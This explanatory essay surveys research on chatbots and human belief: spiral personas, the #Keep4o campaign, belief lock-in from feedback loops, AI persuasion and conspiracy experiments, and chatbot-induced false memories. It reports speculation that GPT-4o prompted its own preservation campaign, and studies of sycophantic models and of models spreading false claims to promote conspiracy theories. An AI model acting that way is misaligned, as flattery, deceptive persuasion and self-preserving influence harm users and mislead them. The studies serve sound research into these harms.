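He considers the first the easiest to refute. If the personas of late 2026 still have the same style, dynamics and users as before, that would count against strong selection. So would personas that routinely spread by several routes at once. He allows that strains would take longer to separate if few people were affected, but says parasitology would then be little help in predicting what happens next.

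The most informative event since Lopez wrote is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A commenter on Douglas's post thinks this ended new cases on any large scale. If that is correct, it is evidence against the parasite view, because a pattern that could really live in many models should have survived the loss of one. Users had seeds and spores ready to carry their personas to other models. The commenter instead attributes the cases to training that rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual talk because some users loved it.

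This is one reader's impression, not a count. Douglas had also allowed that strains might often die out as companies replace their models, which makes his view harder to refute because it is consistent with both spread and extinction. A fair test would collect posts from mid-2025 and late 2026 by the same method and ask people who didn't know the dates to sort them by style, route and apparent harm.

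Another commenter doubts that evolution is involved, because developers produce models by training them, not by breeding them with small inherited errors. Answering a similar doubt, Douglas says that selection can act on texts and habits, as it did on traditional ways of preparing food, which worked although nobody knew why. That is reasonable, but people refined those methods over many generations, while spiral personas had only a few months to develop.

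### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought it back as an option. Lopez at first thought that GPT-4o had found a successful tactic by luck, but later wondered whether it was luck. To support that suspicion, she would need evidence that the chatbot had prompted the campaign, since people who have lost something they like tend to complain without prompting.

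A weaker version of the idea doesn't require the model to scheme. GPT-4o's qualities made users fond of it, so they protested when OpenAI removed it, and OpenAI restored it. In that sense, the model survived for six more months because of its effect on its users. But the same is true of any popular product that a company revives after complaints. Whether the model harmed the users who defended it is a separate question.

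Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025 in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Attachment to GPT-4o as a companion appeared in 402 posts, and practical dependence on it, for instance in the user's work, appeared in 192. Both counts include 93 posts that expressed both. The other 981 posts, about two-thirds of the total, expressed neither.

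Many users objected to how OpenAI had acted. Lai used lists of key phrases to find posts about losing the freedom to choose a model. Among the 72 posts that described this loss explicitly, 31 per cent also mentioned rights or consent, compared with 15 per cent of the other posts. They were not significantly more likely to mention losing a friend. This suggests that anger about choice was partly separate from grief, although a phrase list misses a lot.

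The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so they can't show what share of users felt attached. People who post under a campaign hashtag also have a reason to be dramatic. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts, from August 2025 to March 2026. People gave reasons such as having built up value through long use, finding the replacements inadequate and considering the company's decisions unreasonable.

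On the most charitable reading, these users understood their own interests well. One ran a creative business with GPT-4o's help and lost access to the model without notice. Others had spent months learning to get good work out of it and found GPT-5 less imaginative. OpenAI later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Even attachment need not involve a false belief. A person can know that a program is producing the words and still find them comforting, and someone who says the chatbot calmed him when he was depressed is probably a better judge of that than OpenAI is.

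Some of the users' judgement is also open to doubt. Some wrote that GPT-4o had a soul. The commenter on Lopez's post pointed out that flattery is more appealing to people who don't realise the model flatters everyone. Users may also miss gradual harm. In the three-week experiment with chatbots running on GPT-4o, people assigned to the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those assigned to the neutral one, a difference too small for most people to notice.

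Lai did not measure whether users held false beliefs or whether the model had harmed them, so the campaign is poor evidence for parasitism. Probably only some of the protesters would meet the standard of reflective endorsement. The business owner would still want GPT-4o back after learning exactly how it worked. The user who had named a persona Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," is a harder case. That user may have been mistaken about what Rui was, or may have been accurately describing a style of writing that GPT-5 could not reproduce.

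## How feedback between AI and its users could fix a false belief in a population

Spiral personas spread because some users posted seeds for strangers to try. A belief could also become common without anyone promoting it. Developers train chatbots on what people write and on the answers people prefer, and people then learn from the chatbots. If a mistake enters this loop, people may take a chatbot's agreement as new evidence for it, and their own agreement may then reinforce the mistake in later training.

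Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that the loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that are hard to change with opposing evidence. By "lock-in" they mean that an idea becomes and stays dominant while its rivals dwindle or vanish. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical proof, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations. The AI in the proof only passes on what people tell it, without flattering them as the sycophantic bot in Chandra and colleagues' model does.

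### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Rosa takes a food supplement and wants to know the largest safe daily dose. From her own experience, she guesses 300 milligrams. She and 99 other people tell a chatbot their guesses, and it replies that 300 is about right. Rosa becomes more confident, which is reasonable, since she has in effect heard from 99 other people.

The developer then trains the next version on what users now say, and the new version gives the same figure more firmly. This time Rosa learns almost nothing from the answer, because the other users are mostly repeating what the chatbot last told them. If she treats the new answer as a second survey, she counts the same evidence twice, and so does everyone else. Very little of the answer comes from her own opinion, so she would find the repetition hard to notice.

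Qiu and colleagues think both sides make this mistake in practice. Developers treat people's preferences as though the model had not influenced them, and users see the chatbot as an objective third party.

### The threshold for lock-in

The mathematical model has *N* agents, one AI and *N* − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every agent takes one noisy measurement. An agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements. Its aggregate estimate combines the private one with what it hears from others, giving more weight to sources that claim more precision. Precision can be counted in measurements, so an estimate based on ten measurements is ten times as precise as one based on a single measurement.

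The people hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from everybody. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. Trust works as a discount, so that someone with a trust of 0.2 treats a source claiming 50 measurements as though it had 10. In each round:

AI's claimed precision = its own measurements + (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × each person's last claim

Person's claimed precision = own measurements + λ₂ × the AI's last claim

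The precision people claim therefore comes back to them two rounds later, multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that product is greater than 1, their confidence compounds. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will converge on the truth if and only if the product is 1 or less. When they simulated the equations 15 times with a product of 0.9, the estimates approached the true value, but with a product of 1.1 every run settled on a false one.

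With 101 agents and both trusts at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Claimed precision then quadruples every two rounds, or roughly doubles each round, while the real evidence grows by only one measurement per agent. The equations give these figures:

| Round | Measurements one person has taken | Measurements all 101 agents have taken | Measurements each person claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
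| 5 | 5 | 505 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,010 | 1,019 |
| 15 | 15 | 1,515 | 39,315 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,020 | 1,048,567 |

By round 10 each person claims slightly more evidence than the whole group has collected, and by round 20 about 500 times more. New measurements count for less and less against this inflated confidence. From the second round onwards, at least three-quarters of the weight in a person's estimate comes from the group's measurements in the first two rounds.

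The theorem as printed uses the symbol for the private estimate, but this must be a slip. The proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate estimate, and a private estimate approaches the truth whatever the AI does, because it is an average of independent measurements. So even in a locked-in group, anyone who ignored the AI and kept averaging their own measurements would eventually get the right answer.

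### How far from the truth

In this theorem, a belief counts as false if it never becomes exactly right, so even a very accurate belief can count as false. In the example with 101 agents, the measurement errors are independent and largely cancel out even in the first two rounds. The group's typical final error is less than a tenth of the typical error in a single measurement. A person working alone would need well over 100 rounds to do as well, so for a long time Rosa would be better off listening to the AI than relying on herself. Her belief would be close to the truth, though she would be far too confident in it.

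The result is more worrying if the early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction. Suppose faulty early studies of the supplement made the measurements in the first two rounds 40 milligrams too high on average. If the group pooled its evidence correctly, the resulting error would shrink to 4 milligrams by round 20 and then fade away. With the feedback loop, the error would stay at about 30 milligrams permanently. Lock-in is therefore most dangerous on new subjects, where the first reports are often poor and widely repeated.

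### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The authority saw the group's beliefs and stated its own, and then each simulated person revised their view. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether history would judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the American Supreme Court justice, a failure by her own ideals for not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis.

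In another model, each belief was a number from 0 to 1, with the two extreme positions at the ends of the scale. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two opposing camps with an average near the middle. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. The groups ended near 0.9 or 0.1 on all four topics, and the researchers report the same pattern across eight runs.

The simulation's instructions make this result less surprising. Each simulated person was told that the authority had expertise, assigned a level of trust in it, and required to take an unambiguous stance. The authority was told to choose whichever existing belief best represented its own view. Nobody received new evidence during the 200 rounds. The simulation shows that language models can drift to one extreme under these rules, but it can't show a group settling on a falsehood, because the topics were matters of opinion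 or prediction.

An earlier version of the simulation shows how much such results depend on the design. Simulated users consulted a tutor and then added to and reordered a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list. In one it was research integrity, and in the other it was the thalamus, a part of the brain. The researchers later found that the effect disappeared when they stopped cutting the list back to 100 statements, and they discarded the design.

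### A year of messages to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated, used a language model to list the concepts in the rest, and arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related ones close together. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be, on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (unrelated). Their main analysis used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

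Over the year, this diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may have divided their tasks differently between the two models, though they doubt this explains the whole difference. In a separate exploratory analysis, as people used the chatbot more, diversity tended to fall among heavy users and rise among light users, who may still have been discovering what it could do.

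The researchers then checked whether the trend changed slope on the three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each time. The result was less clear for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, where four of the other five measures showed no significant change and one of those four pointed upwards.

They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, adjusting for the date, the user's language and other differences. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but significantly so on only two. On those two, each update was associated with a small drop of about 0.1, roughly a ninth of the standard deviation that the analysis left unexplained. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not yet certain why this happened. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people use it more for those tasks.

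Less varied messages are weak evidence of false beliefs. The method records which concepts people mention, not what they think about them. In one example from the researchers' instructions, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The term refers to the supposed ability to move one's mind into another reality. The recorded concepts include "reality shifting" and "conspiracy theory", and a believer and a debunker could both produce those entries. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate would look alike by this measure, while a group that agreed about everything could look diverse if it discussed enough subjects. Views also become less varied when people all learn something true.

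### Sad faces and moving dots

Experiments test more directly whether people pick up errors from AI. In the first experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

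The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. They then gave the task to another 50 people, who saw the network's answer after giving their own. Before working with the network, these people chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time, which showed almost no overall bias. They averaged 56.3 per cent while working with it and reached 61.4 per cent by the last block of trials. These figures count each person's first answer, given before they saw the network's answer for that group of faces, so people were not merely copying it.

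When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their minds in 11 per cent of disagreements with a person, compared with 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI. Some of the AI's influence came from being labelled as an AI. People picked up less bias from the same AI when they thought it was a person, and they picked up some bias from human answers when they thought the answers came from an AI.

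The network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced the bias at the same size. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it labelled every group sad, because nothing else in the data helped it predict the answer. This suggests that AI systems will exaggerate human errors most on subjects where people's judgements are least consistent.

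In a second experiment, people estimated what share of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised people's bias by only about 2 points, though the increase reached 5 points in a longer follow-up. An accurate algorithm reduced their errors. People noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's, although the two had equal effects. In a third experiment, participants looked at images of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the images. Afterwards, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent.

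These experiments establish both halves of the loop for simple judgements. However, Glickman and Sharot did not complete the loop by training a second network on the newly biased people's judgements, or test whether the bias lasted. A belief about faces seen for half a second does its holder no harm, and people may be much better at defending their beliefs about medicine or money against an AI's influence.

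*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased AI system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. It also cites evidence that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. If developers use models to select training data, that preference could give extra weight to the models' own earlier output.

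Adding people to a network of AIs may slow the loss of diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups of AIs and people kept a better balance between diversity and creativity. Other experiments, on how opinions spread, found preliminary signs that mixed networks end up less polarised.

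### Whether the assumptions hold

The threshold for lock-in depends on the number of users. With 100 million users, trusts of just over 0.0001 in each direction would be enough, so a popular chatbot would seem to be far beyond the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

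If the AI has a fixed amount of trust to divide among its users, the number of users doesn't affect whether a belief locks in. When people trust the AI at 0.2, lock-in then requires the AI to give its users more combined weight than five fully trusted people. That is possible, but popularity alone is no longer enough to cause it. Lock-in could also weaken if trust fell. In the 101-agent example, if a scandal cut both users' trust in the AI and its trust in them from 0.2 to 0.1, the product would fall to 1, and new evidence would slowly begin to outweigh the false belief.

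The people in the model never talk to each other. Letting them talk would not necessarily help, because the general theorem covers any group whose members double-count what they hear. Six friends who each trust the other five at 0.25 have a total of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so they would lock in even without an AI. Since friends do sometimes correct their mistakes, people must be better than the model assumes at recognising an opinion they have already heard. They may find this harder with a chatbot, which doesn't reveal where its opinions came from.

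*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models a more realistic arrangement, in which people take account of their neighbours' beliefs and a signal from an AI trained on the population's current beliefs. The paper compares how close the final consensus is to the truth with and without the AI. This is the right comparison, because people who talk to one another can end up with false beliefs even without AI. The AI's effect depends partly on whose beliefs it learns from and how quickly it updates.

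Outside checks have little effect in Qiu and colleagues' model once people greatly overestimate how much evidence they have. Suppose that at round 20 somebody publishes a study with 10,000 measurements. If the group had pooled its 2,020 measurements correctly, the study would move the group's estimate 83 per cent of the way to the new result, but people who think they already have a million measurements would move only about 1 per cent of the way. Real people don't weigh evidence by such a formula, though, and some checks are hard to ignore. If a chatbot gave the wrong opening time for a shop, its users would find out when they arrived and the door was locked. Lock-in is more plausible for beliefs that people can't easily test, such as whether a food causes cancer decades later.

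Real models also learn from sources other than their users' opinions, including textbooks, research papers, and mathematics or programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. Qiu and colleagues list such independent sources among the forces that could prevent lock-in. In the 101-agent example, a developer could prevent lock-in by reducing the AI's trust in each user from 0.2 to 0.05. But much of a model's training text comes from people who may have consulted a chatbot. Douglas's worry about personas in training text is one version of this problem.

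*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility that people who choose chatbots to suit their politics will cause the chatbots to diverge. Several groups might then each become fixed in different beliefs, which would make beliefs more varied overall but not necessarily more accurate.

### One shared error and many personal ones

Averaging a group's answers tends to cancel out the mistakes people make separately, but not the ones they share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions that had already been settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. At that level, averaging three models is worth about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for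 people, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent ones.

The correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how similar their reasoning is. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

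Spiro also looked for signs that AI errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the community's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models later gave. They also moved towards the correct answers, and once Spiro allowed for that, he found no significant influence from AI. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he measured. It also compared forecasts from before November with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when the models he tested did not yet exist. The Metaculus community was much more accurate than any of the models, so its members had little reason to defer to them.

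A shared error can harm people even when no single conversation looks harmful. Suppose the safe limit for Rosa's supplement is 300 milligrams and a chatbot tells 50 million people that it is 330. Each answer is polite and close to what the user already believed. A reviewer reading the transcripts one at a time, as the AI raters did in the study by Sharma and colleagues, would find nothing to flag. If the extra dose raised each person's risk of liver damage from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it would cause 5,000 additional cases, and few of those patients would connect their illness with the chatbot.

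If people made separate errors, some would take far too much and others too little. The worst cases would be worse than under a shared error, but they would also be easier to notice. A pharmacist, for example, might see that one customer was buying three times as much as everyone else. Owen's sister could see the flaw in his generator because she hadn't learned her physics from his chatbot. If she had, she might also have believed the generator worked.

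Some beliefs become false because so many people hold them. A chatbot might tell one driver, correctly, that a back road is quicker than the motorway. If it tells 10,000 drivers the same thing on the same morning, they will all sit in a queue on the back road. Drivers would discover this within the hour, but students who had all trained for the same promising profession might not find out for years that it was overcrowded.

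People also stop testing what they regard as settled. The agents in Qiu and colleagues' model keep taking measurements whatever they believe, so the model is too optimistic in this respect. If everyone came to believe that a safe and useful drug was dangerous, nobody would take it, and nobody would gain the experience that could correct them.

A shared error is in one respect easier to fix than a belief held by one person, such as Allan Brooks's theory, which someone had to talk him out of. A developer can correct the chatbot's answer for every user overnight, but first has to learn that it is wrong, most likely from someone whose evidence did not come through the chatbot, such as a toxicologist with her own patients' records.

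## How long AI persuasion lasts, and whether AI can undo a harmful belief

Fixing a chatbot's wrong answer does not change the minds of people who already believed it. A conversation can change what someone believes, the change can last for weeks or months, and the new belief can survive counterarguments. These are separate results, and only a belief that keeps returning after it is corrected is entrenched. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his tap water is unsafe. He might believe it for a year because the subject never comes up again, then drop the belief as soon as a neighbour shows him the test results.

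### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that evidence could do little to change people's belief in conspiracy theories, because these beliefs satisfied needs such as certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never heard a good enough counterargument. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and a general rebuttal can't address the particular evidence that convinced each of them.

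Participants in the experiments, all Americans, described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then used their reasons and rating to try to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

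In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, or about a fifth of its starting level. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and none false. The researchers have since corrected their data. The September 2026 version of the archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), bases the main analyses on 2,044 believers instead of the original paper's 2,190, but still reports a fall of about 20 per cent.

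Most participants became less sure of their theory but did not give it up. In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The effect was weaker, at 5.8 points across the two experiments, for people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. On average, belief in the theory had not changed significantly since the conversation, even though participants had had two months to go back to whatever websites, videos and friends had supported it. The paper describes some of these beliefs as deeply entrenched, meaning strongly held. If an entrenched belief is instead one that recovers after being weakened, most of these were probably not entrenched,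 although nobody recorded whether participants had returned to those sources.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on theories about recent events, which should be harder to rebut because so little is known. The researchers ran them within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a model lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat about something else, and about 6 points more than reading a list of known facts. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more often advised caution while facts were missing.

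The evidence that these conversations protect people against later conspiracy theories is mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had discussed their theory were less likely to suspect that something was being hidden about a second attempt on his life. In a similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a shooting at a Michigan church, the groups did not differ, though people who had discussed their theory scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

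### Talking people into them

AI models can argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of checked claims that were false in conversations where the model argued for the theory. The instructions allowed the models to lie in every row except the third.

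| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

On average, the model was not clearly less persuasive when it argued for a false theory. In the first experiment, participants also rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. But large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory, with 16 per cent of people moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one.

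Unlike the other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seldom followed the instruction to promote a theory. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting theories, partly because it sometimes refused to make the case. When it did make the case, its effect was still 64 per cent of the standard model's, largely because it selected true facts and left out their context, much as the truthful bot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

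After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started, so the AI had changed these beliefs substantially without entrenching them.

Debriefing worked far less well in the old firefighter experiments. One likely reason is that those students heard only that their evidence was worthless, while the second conversation also included arguments against the theory.

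The correction had advantages that are rare in real life. It came within minutes, it followed an admission of deception, and the first chatbot could no longer respond. The participants had also started out undecided. The experiments therefore can't show whether a correction would work on someone who had spent three weeks building a theory with a chatbot and could still talk to that chatbot.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the last experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would publish it. After conversations against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in its favour raised that proportion by at most about 9 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any model. These conversations apparently made people more willing to believe a theory but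 not much more willing to repeat it. If that holds outside experiments, it limits how far beliefs planted by a chatbot will spread.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments concern political policy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no such conversation. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Telling them to use stories or appeal to people's moral values worked less well.

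Talking with GPT-4o was also 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Other researchers have found larger benefits from tailoring, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting. Either way, a chatbot doesn't seem to need to know a person well to change their mind about a policy.

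Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people more when they made more checkable claims. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were rated accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to emphasise information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The models probably became less accurate because they were making so many claims. Telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

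Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional fundraisers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours.

The advantage came mostly from speed and volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, as whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims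 in the conversation.

### What remains months later

The effect of political persuasion faded much more than the reduction in conspiracy beliefs did. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the newer experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

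| What the AI changed | Time since the conversation | What was left of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, lowered | 2 months | No significant loss |
| Views on policy, 2025 experiments | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Views on policy, 2026 experiments | 5–10 months | About 14% |
| Giving to charity | About 4.5 months | None detected |

In the charity experiment, people were asked to give away part of a £1 bonus. Immediately after the conversation, those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

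The persuasive effect seems to fade more slowly as time passes. If it kept losing 60 per cent of what was left every month, only about 0.01 per cent would remain after ten months, far less than the 14 per cent observed. This comparison is rough because the two sets of policy experiments used different models and issues.

Researchers don't know why lowered belief in conspiracy theories lasted better than changed views on policy. Someone who has learned why a supposed clue about the moon landings is mistaken may have little reason to believe it again, while people keep hearing new arguments from both sides about tax or immigration. The conspiracy believers may also have remembered their last rating and wanted to be consistent.

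These figures describe single conversations, most of them shorter than 15 minutes, whereas Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for some 300 hours. Repetition can make up for fading. Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points to a man's confidence and 60 per cent of any gain disappears within a month. After one conversation, he is 4 points above his starting level a month later. If he has a conversation every month, his confidence just after each one settles at

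10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

above where it began. With one every week, it settles at about 49 points. Later conversations would probably add less than the first, so these figures are likely to be too high. But they show how a belief can stay high even though each conversation wears off, as long as the conversations continue. No published experiment appears to have followed people through months of repeated persuasion.

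### False memories from a chatbot interview

A chatbot can also change what people remember, and this may last longer because people need no further argument to believe their own memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked most of them about it. Five of the questions were misleading. One, for instance, suggested that the robbers had arrived by car when they had come on foot. Some participants filled in a survey, some answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and some talked to a language model that affirmed and elaborated on their answers. A control group received no misleading questions.

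The language model produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people on 36.4 per cent of the suggestive questions. A week later the number of false memories was about the same, and people were still more confident in them than people in the control condition were in their errors.

This result is relevant to sycophancy because the survey contained the same false suggestions but no feedback that praised or developed people's answers. It also suggests how a belief could outlast the use of the chatbot that created it. If a chatbot leads a woman to falsely remember her brother threatening her, she will treat the memory as her own evidence, even after she deletes the app. But the participants had no personal connection to the events in the video and nothing at stake. The researchers also did not test whether showing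 people the video again would correct their false memories.

### Turning the system off

If an algorithm keeps a belief in place, the belief should weaken when the algorithm is removed. The best large test of a similar idea is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). For about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed.

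Switching the algorithm on moved several opinions to the right among people who began with the chronological feed. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes among people who began with it on. That group was about three times as large, so the lack of a detectable effect is unlikely to be due to too few participants.

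The researchers attribute this result to the accounts people follow. Those who were new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who had used the algorithm before the study kept following the same accounts after it was turned off. The algorithm may therefore have changed which accounts users chose to follow, and those accounts could keep supplying similar material without it.

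The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues did not directly test whether switching the algorithm off reverses its effects, because nobody had it switched on and then off again. It compared two groups who had been using different feeds before the study and who may have differed in other ways. The contrast remained after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but differences in personality could still explain it. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for a group of new users and then switch it off for half of them.

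People who lose access to a chatbot persona may also still have the manifesto they wrote with the chatbot, the forum where they posted it and the friends they made there. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model that many of these users depended on. Researchers could have tracked whether those users' beliefs weakened afterward, but no published study seems to have done so.

### What ended some of the spirals

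Most of what is known about how people leave delusional spirals comes from a few who told journalists or doctors about it. A second chatbot, which had not taken part in the original conversation, persuaded Brooks that his belief was false. In September 2025, CNN interviewed a father in New York State who had come to think ChatGPT was sentient and had built a computer system in his basement to house it. He recognised his own experience while reading a newspaper article about Brooks. Other cases ended with antipsychotic treatment or, among the persona users Lopez followed, with an especially blatant falsehood.

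In the first two cases, the correction came from outside the conversation, and the man did not have to trust a relative who had already doubted him. That may be why it succeeded where Brooks's brother had failed. A story about a stranger with the same grand discovery is also especially hard to explain away, because it suggests that the chatbot says such things to many people.

But these interviews come from people who recovered, and they may not know what changed their minds. Brooks already had doubts. Someone with firmer beliefs might have read the same article and concluded that only the other man was deluded. The accounts suggest ideas for treatment but can't show how often any would work.

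### Remedies and what each one acts on

Making models less agreeable can reduce the support they give to a harmful belief. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from the conspiracy experiments, where an instruction to be accurate greatly reduced the harm a model did to people's beliefs. However, those models had been told to persuade people, and no comparable trial has tested a less sycophantic model on people who already have a delusion.

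Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, and had a language model score the replies out of 10. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-mini scored almost the same for empathy (8.7 and 8.8), although some users fear that a safer model will be colder. The newer model was better at recognising a crisis (9.2 compared with 8.4) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.3 compared with 9.7). No real users took part, and none of the scores measured whether a model encouraged or weakened a false belief.

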